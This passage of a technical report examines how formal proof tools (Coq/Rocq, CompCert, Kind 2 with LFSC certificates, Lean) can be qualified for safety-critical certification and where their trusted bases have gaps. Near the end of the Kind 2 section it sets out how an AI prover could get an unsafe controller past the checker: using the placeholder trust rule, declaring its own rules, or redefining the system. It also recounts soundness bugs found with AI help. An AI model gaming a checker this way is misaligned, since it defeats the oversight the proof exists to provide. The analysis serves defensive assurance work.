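That leaves the main theorem, which only a person can compare with the product's purpose. Many of the style rules exist for this reason. For example, Coq lets a developer define automatic conversions that do not appear on the page, such as one that turns the number 0 into "false" and every other number into "true". A theorem can then mean something other than what it appears to mean. Developers must justify these conversions, and evaluators must make Coq display them.

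Developers must also keep their proof scripts readable, and ANSSI suggests splitting any script longer than about 100 lines. An AI model could follow this rule fully, but nobody would read the result. This matters little for soundness, because the kernel checks the proof however untidy the script is. But if nobody reads the theorem's statement, hypotheses and definitions, the remaining rules lose most of their value.

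ANSSI requires hardly any evidence about how Coq was developed. It mentions that the developers have improved their testing, but it does not ask projects for the developers' records. It concentrates on the version, the settings, the second check and the reading of the theorem. This suits a widely used tool with a public list of its critical bugs. However, ANSSI describes its writing rules as protection against inadvertent inconsistencies, and an AI model that tries thousands of proofs might find contradictory hypotheses that a human developer would never find by accident. The rule requiring a consistent example would therefore matter more for such a model.

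### CompCert and its proof

Compilers make errors that can undermine a proof about source code. *Trust in compilers, code generators, and software verification tools* (Leroy, 2018) illustrates this with several studies. In the best known, from 2011, Yang and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs to test compilers. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid input and silently generated wrong code for other valid input. In an earlier study, Eide and Regehr found wrong code for a certain kind of memory access in all 13 production-quality compilers they tested.

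Leroy and his colleagues wrote CompCert from scratch along with its proof, which took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of Coq. (By 2023 the code had grown to 135,000 lines, according to Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*.) Its main theorem is roughly this:

Whenever the compiler turns a source program p into an assembly program t, every behaviour b that t can show is the same as, or improves on, some behaviour b′ that p can show.

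"Improves" covers cases such as a source program that would stop with an error, where the compiled program may do something better defined. The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. It gives no useful guarantee for a source program whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined, such as one that reads from an invalid memory address. The guarantee also stops at assembly language, one step before the file that the processor runs.

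The theorem also depends on CompCert's definition of C, which someone has to compare with the official standard, a document that Leroy calls "a mess". One method is to run the same random Csmith program through CompCert, the ordinary compiler GCC, and an interpreter that follows CompCert's definition directly. If the interpreter and GCC agree but CompCert differs, the fault is probably in one of the unproved parts of CompCert. If CompCert and the interpreter agree but GCC differs, either GCC has a bug or CompCert's definition of C is wrong.

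### Qualifying CompCert for nuclear use

MTU, a German engine manufacturer, used CompCert for the control software of an engine and qualified it under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear safety software. Leroy's 2018 presentation includes part of an account of the project by Daniel Kästner and colleagues. For every tool, MTU looks for evidence of structured development, sufficient experience from users and validation of reliable operation. It kept this strategy for CompCert in spite of the proof, and divided the route from source code to executable file into stages:

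| Stage | Tool | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing, which expands abbreviations in the source code | a well-used version of GCC | a test suite that covers the few features MTU's coding rules allow |
| Parsing | CompCert | the proof for some parts, and a public validation suite for the rest |
| Compilation to assembly language, with all optimisations | CompCert | the proof |
| Assembling and linking, which produce the executable file | GCC | a record of use, the validation suite, and a comparison by another tool, Valex |

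Leroy describes Valex as an unverified program that compares the executable file with the assembly program CompCert intended.

The theorem does not cover undefined behaviour, so MTU also used a code analyser, Astrée, to show that the control software never did anything undefined. MTU could have checked the coding rules by hand, but an automatic checker was more reliable, though it needed validation itself. Relying on CompCert's proof therefore led to qualification work on other tools. Before using the software on a real engine, MTU tested it in a simulator and found no sign of a compiler error.

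The proof replaced the hardest part of ordinary compiler qualification, which is showing that the optimisations are correct. MTU had run its previous compiler without optimisation, partly to reduce the risk of compiler errors, but had enough confidence in CompCert to switch optimisation on. Kästner and colleagues report that the calculated upper limit on processor load fell by about 28 per cent, and the limit on stack memory by about 40 per cent. These gains do not show that CompCert produces faster code than its competitors, because the previous compiler was not allowed to optimise.

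Leroy has also considered how the proof might count under DO-330, after discussions with two aircraft manufacturers. A C compiler whose output nobody verified would need TQL-1 for Level A software. He suggested treating CompCert's documents as follows:

| DO-330 document | In CompCert | How someone verifies the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Tool operational requirements | English text | People compare the text with the Coq specification |
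| Tool requirements | Coq specification | Coq checks the proof |
| Low-level requirements | The compiler, written in Coq's own language | Coq translates it automatically into OCaml |
| Source code | OCaml program | |

The main saving would be that reviewers could ignore the compiler's algorithms and optimisations, which are not part of the specification. They would need to review about 2,500 lines of Coq and another 5,000 lines of supporting theory, but they would have to be fluent in Coq and expert in the C standard.

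The automatic translation into OCaml would be harder to justify. In 2015 the translator had few users and no real test suite, and the program it generated was too large to review by hand, at 30,000 lines plus 20,000 for the parser. Leroy called the scheme speculation. Nobody had tried to qualify a C compiler this way, and he thought doing so might not be worth the cost.

### Should a proof count for more than development records?

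Leroy begins his argument for proof by noting that a compiler must handle any program that anyone might write, while a test suite covers very few of them. Yet the property that matters is easy to state, and a proof establishes it for every program. Development records are less direct evidence. They show that people planned, reviewed and tested the compiler, but even a careful team can misunderstand an optimisation.

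The compiler studies support him only partly. They show that ordinary good practice leaves serious bugs in compilers, but not how many bugs would remain after the strictest process, TQL-1, because ordinary compilers do not go through anything like it.

A proof is also easier to audit than a design review, which a regulator cannot rerun years later. At Darlington the regulator could inspect only samples of the manual work, but Lawford and Wassyng point out that with automated tools a regulator can recheck everything by running them again.

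The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) is a common position of 11 regulators and technical bodies, including the successor to the regulator that licensed Darlington. In addition to evidence about the product, they call for evidence about the development process actually followed and the competence of the staff. They take development tools into account as far as these affect the software's dependability, and they consider their positions applicable to AI as well. The applicant and the regulator must agree at the start of a project on the types of evidence the applicant will use.

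There are good reasons for this position. A proof covers only what its theorem covers, so someone has to account for the rest, such as the preprocessor and linker in MTU's case. The specification may be wrong, and only competent people can find that out. Records also connect the proof to the tool version the project installed. Lawford and Wassyng, who strongly favour formal methods, still advise against using them to reduce testing, because testing checks the real system and not just the model that a proof is about.

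The disagreement is partly about cost. Participants in the 2015 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl found that some less strict standards, such as those for cars, can require more of formal tools because they do not specifically address formal methods. A developer who spends years on a proof may therefore receive no credit for it and still have to produce all the usual records.

MTU's approach is the most convincing of the three because MTU decided stage by stage what the proof covers. For the compilation stage, the proof deserves more weight than records of reviews and unit tests because it covers every input, but it deserves no weight for preprocessing and linking. MTU did not let the proof replace its general requirements for structured development and user experience, and the case does not show whether doing so would have been safe.

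The shuttle's proof checker would be a better candidate for such a replacement than a C compiler. Its specification would be the rules of the logic, which are far shorter and less open to dispute than a definition of C. If someone proved in Coq that the checker accepts only proofs that follow those rules, records of how its developers wrote the rule-checking code would add little. Records and tests would still be necessary for the compiler, the installed version and the routine that reads the certificate. The proof would also rely on Coq's kernel, which is itself a proof checker, so the authority would first need a reason to trust that kernel.

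## Qualifying a checker in place of the tool it checks: the Kind 2 trial

Engineers have tried to qualify a proof checker under DO-330 instead of the program that produces the proofs. That program was Kind 2, a model checker, which automatically determines whether a described system can ever violate a given property. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, Rockwell Collins led the study from 2014 to 2016, with the University of Iowa as subcontractor. NASA commissioned it, with encouragement from the FAA, because formal tools had rarely gone through qualification.

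The qualification was simulated, so no authority had to accept the result. The team first prepared the evidence that DO-330 would require for Kind 2. It then investigated whether Kind 2 could produce proof certificates, and whether a project could qualify the program that checks them instead of Kind 2 (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*). The approach worked technically, but the proofs had a serious gap, which Kind 2 still has by default.

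### Why a model checker is hard to qualify

When a model checker finds a violation, it prints the sequence of steps that leads to it, and an engineer can replay them. Most model checkers give no evidence when they find no violation, even though a safety case relies on that result.

Kind 2 runs several search methods at once and sends the formulas they produce to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables can make a logical formula true. The major solvers have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of heavily optimised code, and users still find bugs in mature ones. Tinelli (2015), in *Issues, challenges and opportunities in the qualification of formal method tools*, considers traditional qualification of these solvers infeasible.

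He contrasts them with Alt-Ergo, a French solver of about 10,000 lines that went through qualification for Airbus's work on the A350. The qualification package included about 600 tests and a 65-page description of the solver's rules, and every feature outside its scope had to be switched off. The work took two to three person-months. The qualification applied only to version 0.94, so any later version would have to go through it again.

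Besides size, engineers' limited knowledge of formal methods is an obstacle. Participants in the 2015 Dagstuhl seminar noted that most avionics developers do not know which formal tools suit which problems, that the tools take different levels of expertise to use well, and that few practising engineers understand soundness well.

One alternative is to prove the model checker correct once and for all, as Leroy's team did for the CompCert compiler. Mebsout and Tinelli (2016), in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, rejected this because it would take enormous effort and any change to the tool would mean redoing proofs. Instead, they had Kind 2 produce a certificate for each result, which takes much less human work but adds computing time to every run.

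### The first certificate: k-induction

Mebsout and Tinelli explain the method with a small program in Lustre, a language for systems that run in steps. At each step the program reads two numbers, a and b, and outputs a number c. The first output is 1. After that, c is the larger of its previous value and a + b. The property P is that c is positive whenever a and b are both positive.

Kind 2 translates the program into formulas. I describes the possible first states, and T describes how one state can follow another, with a prime marking values in the later state:

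- I: v = a + b and c = 1
- T: v′ = a′ + b′ and c′ = the larger of c and v′
- P: if a > 0 and b > 0, then c > 0

Ordinary induction shows that P holds in the first state, and that if P holds in one state, it holds in the next. In k-induction, the second part may assume that P held in the previous k states, which makes it easier to prove. The first part must then show that P holds in each of the first k states.

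A certificate consists of a number k and a formula φ, which may be stronger than P. It is valid if three conditions hold, where "⊨" means that the right side is true whenever the left side is:

- Base: I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₁) ⊨ φ(xᵢ₋₁), for every i from 1 to k
- Step: φ(x₀) ∧ … ∧ φ(xₖ₋₁) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ⊨ φ(xₖ)
- Implication: φ(x) ⊨ P(x)

For the small program, k = 1 and φ = P are enough. The base condition holds because c starts at 1. The step condition holds because, if a′ and b′ are positive, so is their sum, and c′ is at least as large as the sum. The implication is trivial because φ and P are the same.

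Other systems need a larger k or a stronger φ. Suppose the shuttle's controller has a maintenance mode that lasts one step, after which the shuttle accelerates regardless of obstacles. The shuttle never starts in this mode and no other mode leads to it, so this acceleration never happens. But the step condition fails for k = 1, because a state in maintenance mode can satisfy the property just before a state that violates it. The condition holds for k = 2, because a violation would then need a state that leads to maintenance mode, and there is none. k can also stay at 1 if φ includes the condition that the controller is not in maintenance mode.

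Kind 2's search methods find both kinds of certificate. One method increases k until P can be proved, while another, called IC3, keeps k at 1 and builds a stronger φ. Kind 2 then tries to reduce k and remove unnecessary parts of φ. In the 2016 experiments, this step shortened φ for 42 per cent of the problems, by 74 per cent on average. For one problem it removed 236 of 243 parts.

An SMT solver checks each of the three conditions by looking for values that make the left side true and the right side false. It reports "unsat" if there are none. A project that stopped here would have to trust the solver instead of Kind 2's search.

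### From the solver's answers to a proof

The next tool in the chain was CVC4, a solver that could produce a proof of each "unsat" answer. Kind 2 combined the three proofs into one, in a language called LFSC. The LFSC checker then tested the whole proof.

LFSC is a general framework with no fixed set of rules. The checker reads the rules from separate files, called signatures, and then reads the proof. Each rule declares what it needs and what it yields. For example, one rule takes proofs of t₁ = t₂ and t₂ = t₃ and yields a proof of t₁ = t₃. A rule can also include a small program for the checker to run. The rule for k-induction uses such programs to compute the base and step formulas from I, T, φ and k, and then requires a proof of each. Kind 2 therefore cannot substitute easier formulas for the ones k-induction requires.

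On paper, this satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, since a small program checks everything that Kind 2 and CVC4 produce.

### The second certificate: comparing two translations

The first certificate is about the formulas I, T and P, so it proves nothing about the Lustre program if Kind 2 translated the program incorrectly. The translation is risky because it also simplifies the program, for example by removing parts that do not affect the property.

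Mebsout and Tinelli dealt with this by using a second translator. JKind, a model checker from Rockwell Collins, also reads Lustre, but a different team wrote it, in Java instead of OCaml. Kind 2 takes JKind's translation and its own, gives both the same inputs, and tries to prove that the property has the same truth value in both at every step:

P₁(x₁) ⇔ P₂(x₂)

This is a property of a system, so Kind 2 can prove it by k-induction and produce a second certificate in the same format. The two translations need to agree only on the inputs and the property. The first certificate shows that the property always holds in Kind 2's translation, so the second in effect shows that it also holds in JKind's.

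In their July 2016 talk, *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers*, Mebsout and Tinelli compare this to the verification of dissimilar software versions described in section 12.3.2 of DO-178C. It is uncertain how much credit it would earn. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative method of qualification, but Pothon points out that it does not define their effect.

The comparison cannot detect a mistake that both translators make, such as a shared misreading of the Lustre manual. It can also miss some mistakes that only one of them makes. Suppose a fault in Kind 2's translator adds the condition c′ = 0 to T in the small program. T already requires c′ to be the larger of c and v′, which is at least 1 because c starts at 1. No value of c′ meets both conditions, so the translated program has a first step but no second. Kind 2 could then "prove" that c never exceeds 5, although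 the real program outputs 100 as soon as a + b is 100. The comparison would not expose the fault, because the two translations agree on the first step and the combined system has no second.

An engineer could catch this fault by checking that the translated program can run for many steps with varied inputs. As a similar safeguard, ANSSI's rules for Coq require an example that satisfies all the hypotheses at once.

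### Results and running time

Mebsout and Tinelli tested the chain on academic and industrial problems, including controllers from railways and aerospace. They used only problems that Kind 2 could solve within five minutes. For about 80 per cent of these, they produced a proof of the property and the LFSC checker accepted it. For about 60 per cent, they obtained a complete proof that included the comparison of translations. Most failures occurred because CVC4 could not yet produce the proofs that the chain needed.

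The whole chain generally took less than ten times as long as proving the property alone. The slowest stages were comparing the translations and simplifying the certificates.

Checking can take longer than finding the answer. Tinelli's earlier measurements, in seconds, cover only the first certificate and its check by a solver:

| Problem | k | Proving the property | Generating the certificate | Checking the certificate |
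|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small program above | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| WBS | 26 | 806 | 866 | 2,036 |
| Leader_Selection | 41 | 1,247 | 1,026 | 4,049 |
| Pilot_Flying | 52 | 3,342 | 5,581 | 10,628 |

This need not contradict the principle that proofs are easier to check than to find, because a pair (k, φ) is only an outline of a proof and the solver has to find the rest. The work also grows quickly with k. At k = 52, the base condition alone contains 1,326 copies of T, compared with one at k = 2. The LFSC proof, by contrast, is meant to record every step.

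### The trusted base and the placeholder rule

Mebsout and Tinelli list three things that a user has to trust:

- the LFSC checker, which has 5,300 lines of C++;
- the rules, which take up 444 lines;
- the assumption that Kind 2 and JKind do not have identical defects that would escape the comparison.

The checker is small compared with an SMT solver, though much larger than the 300 lines of Python that check Metamath proofs. The 444 lines of rules need at least as much attention as the C++, because an incorrect rule makes every proof that uses it unreliable. Mebsout and Tinelli said in their talk that they planned to test the checker and to prove the rules correct in a proof assistant such as Coq.

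The list also omits a possible fault in the step where Kind 2 reads JKind's translation and writes both translations into the final proof. If Kind 2 mistakenly wrote its own translation twice, the comparison would succeed, but only because it compared that translation with itself.

More seriously, the rules included a placeholder, trust_f, which derives any formula from no premises. CVC4 used trust_f wherever it could not yet record a proof, mainly for arithmetic and for the simplifications it makes before its main search.

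One proof from the talk, about a program that detects when a signal switches on, shows how much the placeholder could leave unproved. Each of the proof's three parts uses the placeholder to derive both "false" and "not false", a contradiction. None uses the formula that CVC4 was supposed to refute, so the same lines would pass the checker even if the program violated the property. CVC4 had probably reduced each formula to "false" during its first simplification, without recording how. The answer was right, but the only evidence for it was CVC4's own calculation, which the proof was meant to replace.

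Mebsout and Tinelli do not report how many of the accepted proofs contained the placeholder, so we cannot tell from the figure of 80 per cent how often the checker verified all of the reasoning. They called the limitation temporary and expected the rule to disappear as CVC4 improved.

According to Kind 2's current manual, *Proof Certificates*, the proofs now come from cvc5, CVC4's successor, and still contain "holes" by default. The rule used for these holes is now called trust. An optional setting makes each hole smaller but probably increases their number. It is off by default because the more detailed proofs take much longer to generate, are orders of magnitude larger, and take longer to check.

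Smaller holes are still an improvement because each covers a limited step. A project could list these steps and test each one separately with a second solver. Until someone does this, cvc5 belongs in the trusted base, and a project cannot claim to depend only on the checker and its rules.

The way the checker reports its result is also risky. A full proof produces three "success" messages, while a proof without the comparison of translations produces one. But according to the Kind 2 manual, both cases give a return code of 0, the number other programs usually read to see whether a command succeeded. An automatic release system that checked only this code would accept a controller whose translation nobody had compared.

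### What the substitution saves

A checker qualified in place of Kind 2 needs the same qualification level that Kind 2 would, because the project would claim the same certification credit for either program. That level is TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the project used the results to drop other checks on Level A or B software.

Qualifying the checker takes less work because it is smaller and more stable than the tool it checks. Documenting every function, as TQL-4 requires, is realistic for the checker's 5,300 lines but not for a model checker combined with a solver of 100,000 lines or more. Size matters less at TQL-5, but specifying what a checker must reject is still easier than specifying every result of a search.

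Qualifying the checker also makes updates simpler. The Iowa team could replace CVC4 with cvc5 or add a new search method without affecting the checker's qualification, as long as the rules stayed the same. In practice the rules changed too, because cvc5 has its own signature files. To keep its qualification, a project has to freeze the rule files along with the checker.

Qualification would also have exposed the placeholder. A sensible operational requirement is that the checker shall reject a formula that no rule or earlier line justifies. The checker fails this requirement with the placeholder among its rules. The project would have to either remove the rule, and most likely lose many of the proofs, or state openly that it also relies on the solver.

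NASA funded a parallel study by Kestrel Technology, with Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies. According to NASA's companion page, the study simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, and CodeHawk, which analyses code without running it. The final report, *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy* (Bush, Oglesby and colleagues), also assesses soundness issues for three categories of formal tool and examines ways to reduce the risk of using several tools in a chain. Such chains matter here because Kind 2's result passed through two translators, a solver and a checker before anyone could use it.

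### The same approach in industry

Industrial tools use the same division of labour without formal proofs. *ASTERIOS Checker* (2020) describes a verification tool for ASTERIOS, a product with a relatively complex code generator for safety-critical real-time systems. The paper advocates qualifying the checker under DO-330 and using it to automate verification, so that developers can keep the complex generator even for software at the highest level. Cofer described the same advantage in 2015. ASTERIOS's developers wrote the 2020 paper and have an interest in the strategy.

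RT-Tester, which generates tests for cars, trains and aircraft, is an earlier example. In *Efficient and Trustworthy Tool Qualification for Model-Based Testing Tools*, Brauer, Peleska and Schulze (2012) used error detection to avoid qualifying the tool's most complex parts, including the solver that computes test data.

Both cases support the general approach, but an AI model's errors, unlike a code generator's, might change in response to the checker's verdicts.

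### Solvers and model checkers since the trial

Certificates are most established for SAT solvers, which handle formulas built only from true-or-false variables. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, the annual international SAT competitions audit solvers' answers with formally verified checkers, including cake_lpr and cake_pb. Their verification removes much of the uncertainty that remains about the LFSC checker, whose developers had only planned to prove its rules correct.

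The range of problems has also widened. According to the VeriPB documentation, solvers for scheduling-type constraints, graph problems and several kinds of optimisation now use the proof format of VeriPB, a checker for constraints on sums of true-or-false variables. Oertel's thesis presents a certification system of this kind for several optimisation solvers that researchers had thought out of reach. Because one checker serves all these solvers, it has to be verified or qualified only once.

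*The ProoVer Competition* (Cailler and Guilloud, 2025) announced a competition for programs that check the proofs of automatic theorem provers. If the organisers include many invalid proofs, the results could be useful evidence for qualification, since ordinary use produces few such proofs.

Model checkers are harder to deal with because they transform a system before they analyse it. For example, a model checker may skip the first k steps, in which a circuit only resets itself, and prove the property from there on. The resulting φ is true of the simplified system but not necessarily of the original. In *A Theorem Prover Based Approach for SAT-Based Model Checking Certification*, Sindoni, Pasini and colleagues used PVS, the theorem prover from the Darlington project, to prove general theorems about such transformations. A model checker then has to output only φ and a few details, such as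 the number of steps it skipped, and PVS builds the rest of the proof. They tested this on results from the model checkers nuXmv and PdTRAV.

The proofs by Sindoni and colleagues have a gap in almost the same place as Kind 2's. PVS passes the final logical formulas to the solver Yices and accepts its answers without a proof. They first used PVS's own methods for this step, but those were too slow for large problems. They note that some solvers can produce proofs, which could close the gap, but PVS does not yet support this.

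Other researchers have the model checker build a "witness circuit", a modified copy of the system for which φ is easy to check. Sindoni and colleagues acknowledge that checking is faster this way, but the developers of every model checker have to add the feature to their tool.

### The braking controller and the Kind 2 chain

An AI model could write the shuttle's controller in Lustre, and Kind 2 could then try to prove that the controller never commands acceleration when an obstacle is within stopping distance. If Kind 2 failed to find a suitable φ, the AI model could propose one. A wrong guess would do no harm because the solver would find that one of the three conditions fails. The AI model would not write any of the LFSC proof, so the placeholder would be a risk only if cvc5 made a mistake.

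The situation is much worse if the AI model writes the LFSC proof itself. It could then get the proof accepted without finding an obscure bug in the C++ code, because the trust rule would let it derive the conclusion in a single line. A model trained to produce accepted proofs might well learn this shortcut, even if nobody intended it to.

Removing the trust rule would not be enough. In LFSC, a proof file introduces the program's variables with the same kind of declaration that a signature file uses for rules. An AI model could therefore use its proof file to declare a new rule stating that the controller is safe. The proof file also contains the definitions of I, T and P, so the model could define a different controller and prove the theorem about that one instead.

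The operator can prevent both by having a trusted program write the file's declarations and definitions, leaving the AI model to supply only the proof steps. A filter would reject any submission that contained a declaration or used the trust rule. The filter and the program would then belong to the trusted base and need qualification along with the checker.

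## Lean and the checking of proofs written by AI

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant, and AI models write more proofs in it than in any other proof assistant. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, mentions that the AI company Anthropic formalised the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone is likely to read. The paper also reports a much shorter, invalid proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault that Trail of Bits had found with an AI model's help.

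To qualify Lean, a project would have to determine which parts of a large system must be correct, and how well those parts hold up against a prover that is good at finding their faults.

### From source text to accepted theorem

A proof goes through several stages before it becomes an accepted theorem:

1. The parser reads the source text. A file can define its own notation, so the same characters can mean different things in different files.
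2. The elaborator fills in details that the author left out, such as what kind of number a variable stands for. It also runs tactics, which are small programs that build proofs.
3. The kernel checks the completed proof.
4. Lean saves the theorem in a compiled file, and other files can then import it.

The elaborator's choices can change what a theorem means. Suppose the shuttle's specification requires that the distance to an obstacle minus the stopping distance is never below zero. If Lean treats both distances as natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 5 − 12 is 0 and every controller meets the requirement. If it treats them as integers, 5 − 12 is −7, and a controller that allows this fails the requirement. The kernel would accept a correct proof of either version.

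Errors in tactics are harmless by comparison, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Lean represents a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B, and modus ponens applies that function to a proof of A. The kernel has to confirm that the argument has type A, a step that the faulty checker in the shuttle example left out.

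The kernel must also check whether two expressions are equal by calculation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. It therefore needs routines for arithmetic on very large numbers, and it keeps a cache of earlier comparisons to avoid repeating them. The official kernel is a C++ program, so the trusted base also includes a C++ compiler, Lean's runtime (the code that manages memory while Lean runs), the operating system and the processor.

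Axioms are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. According to Lean's *Axioms*, Lean provides three that are known to be consistent and tracks which axioms each proof uses. A file can add others, and if two of them contradict each other, every statement can be proved, including false ones.

Native evaluation is a shortcut that makes Lean's trusted base much larger. Lean compiles a calculation, runs it, and accepts the result through an extra axiom, so the result is only as reliable as the compiler and any fast routine that replaces a logical definition. Trail of Bits found a string-slicing routine whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition for certain extreme inputs. The fault was outside the kernel but affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

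### What each kind of check relies on

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group. The manual then describes four checks, from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it does | What the user still has to trust |
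|---|---|---|
| Blue double ticks in the editor | Show that the kernel accepted the proof, given everything the file imports | The authors of the imported files were honest, checked their own proofs and added no unsound axioms |
| Printing the axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs and extra axioms, including those in imported files | The authors of the imported files were honest |
| lean4checker | Reads the compiled files and puts every proof through the kernel again | Nobody corrupted the compiled files, compromised the computer or changed how Lean reads the statement |
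| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, checks it again outside and compares its statement with a trusted copy | The trusted copy, the sandbox and comparator itself |

All four also depend on the kernel, the runtime and the hardware, and on someone having understood the statement correctly.

The manual recommends comparator only for high-risk uses, such as proof competitions with large rewards. The shuttle's proof belongs in that group. Comparator uses a sandbox because Lean tactics can perform arbitrary actions when they run, so just building the AI model's file could compromise the computer checking it.

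Faster services omit this protection. The AI mathematics company Axiom offers a proof check, *verify_proof*, that can handle many proofs because it assumes the Lean environment is behaving correctly. Axiom warns that a sufficiently creative adversary could make an invalid proof look valid, and directs users with untrusted code to slower tools. A developer might reasonably use the fast check to train a prover, but should not rely on it to release a controller.

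Neither lean4checker nor comparator can check a proof that uses native evaluation, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Banning native evaluation would rule out bv_decide, a tactic that handles the fixed-width binary arithmetic that processors use. The shuttle's operator would have to either use slower proofs about this arithmetic or allow native evaluation and add the compiler to the trusted base.

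A filter that enforces the ban should list the permitted axioms, not the forbidden ones. The manual says native evaluation appears as the axiom Lean.trustCompiler, but in Trail of Bits' example the axiom had an automatically generated name. A filter that looked only for the documented name would have missed it.

### The faults of summer 2026

According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness fault in Lean 3's kernel during its whole release history. Lean 4 had a very different summer in 2026. Between 22 July and 14 September, its developers repaired eight soundness faults in the kernel and the code around it:

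| Version | Kind of fault | Would comparator, using the official kernel, have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | The kernel accepted a definition with a leftover variable | Yes |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | The kernel did not check an argument in one kind of data type | No |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | A fault in the module system | Yes |
| 4.33.0 | A clash between a user's names and the kernel's internal names | Yes |
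| 4.33.0 | The kernel failed to recognise that a type might be a statement | No |
| 4.34.0 (14 September) | The result of a comparison depended on which comparisons came before it | Probably not |
| 4.34.0 | A test answered "no" when it should have rejected the expression | Probably not |
| 4.34.0 | A counter in the memory manager could overflow | Probably not |

The August entries come from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), which states whether each repair affects comparator's users. It also lists one possible soundness issue, which the table omits, and several precautionary changes. "Probably not" is an inference from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), which says that the last three faults matter for proofs from untrusted sources.

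AI models helped find most of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the three repaired in September. Trail of Bits found the string fault, which is a ninth case if we count native evaluation, while using GPT-5.6.

The best-known case began on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The proof had no declared gaps, and Lean accepted it. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small example and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

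The fault closely resembles the missing comparison in the shuttle example. Lean lets users define data types that contain other data types, and in one such case the kernel never checked that an argument had the right type. Lean's elaborator does check it, so ordinary source code could not trigger the fault, but a program running inside Lean could trigger it by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

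The string fault took longer to resolve. A developer proposed a fix for its memory error about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it within about three hours, but the mismatch between the two versions of the routine lasted five days.

These repairs came quickly after the faults were reported. But the string fault had been in every stable version until then, and anyone who found it earlier could have used it without telling the developers.

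The repairs invalidated the Collatz "disproof", but they do not seem to have invalidated the proof of any genuine theorem. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers for Lean, uses Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, as one of its tests. The official kernel of version 4.35.0, which came after all these repairs, accepts the whole library, as do more than 20 other entries. One would expect this if only deliberately constructed input could trigger the faults.

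Lean 3's clean record now looks less reassuring, because it covers years in which few people searched hard for faults. Lean 4's kernel also looked much safer before people searched it with capable models. But Lean 4's kernel is a different program and handles more kinds of data type itself, so its faults do not show that Lean 3 had similar ones.

### Rocq's longer list

Rocq, formerly Coq, has a longer public record. Its developers keep a list of critical bugs since version 8.0, including some they have not yet fixed. Researchers estimate the long-run rate at roughly one critical bug a year.

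Recent cases concern two safeguards, one of which is Rocq's requirement that recursive functions terminate. A function that calls itself forever would act as a circular argument and could "prove" anything. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* reports that the termination check overlooked calls between functions defined together. Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard are credited with this report.

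The other safeguard arranges types in levels, called universes, so that no type can contain itself and produce a paradox. Users can switch this check off for part of a file. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) describes a fault in which Rocq did not fully restore the check at the end of that part.

A related fault affects the command that lists a proof's assumptions. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* explains that the command can report no assumptions even when a proof relies on a step made with the universe check turned off. The separate checker coqchk rejects the proof's file, which supports ANSSI's rule that evaluators must run this checker. Rocq's developers list the fault as unfixed and rate the risk as moderate for users who don't run coqchk.

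Several of these entries have CVE numbers, the software industry's identifiers for security vulnerabilities. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) describes a Lean fault that also has one. CVE numbers help with qualification, since even TQL-5 requires the user to analyse a tool's known problems. The severity scores are less useful. The termination and universe faults both scored 6.8 out of 10, or "medium", but any false acceptance is critical for a checker that alone decides whether a shuttle may run.

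The two records are not a fair measure of which system is safer, because Rocq's list covers far more years and the number of faults found depends on how hard people look. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz case, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

### Independent kernels

Lean can export a proof as a file that other programs can check. The main independent checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote another checker, lean4lean, in Lean itself. Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from Lean's C++ kernel, likely shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation".

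Four of the summer's faults show how much the independence matters:

| Fault | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in a data type (July) | did not have it | had it |
| Comparison that depended on earlier ones (September) | caught both known exploits | not reported |
| Test that answered "no" instead of rejecting (September) | had it | probably did not have it |
| Memory counter that could overflow (September) | did not have it | probably exposed, because it runs on Lean's runtime |

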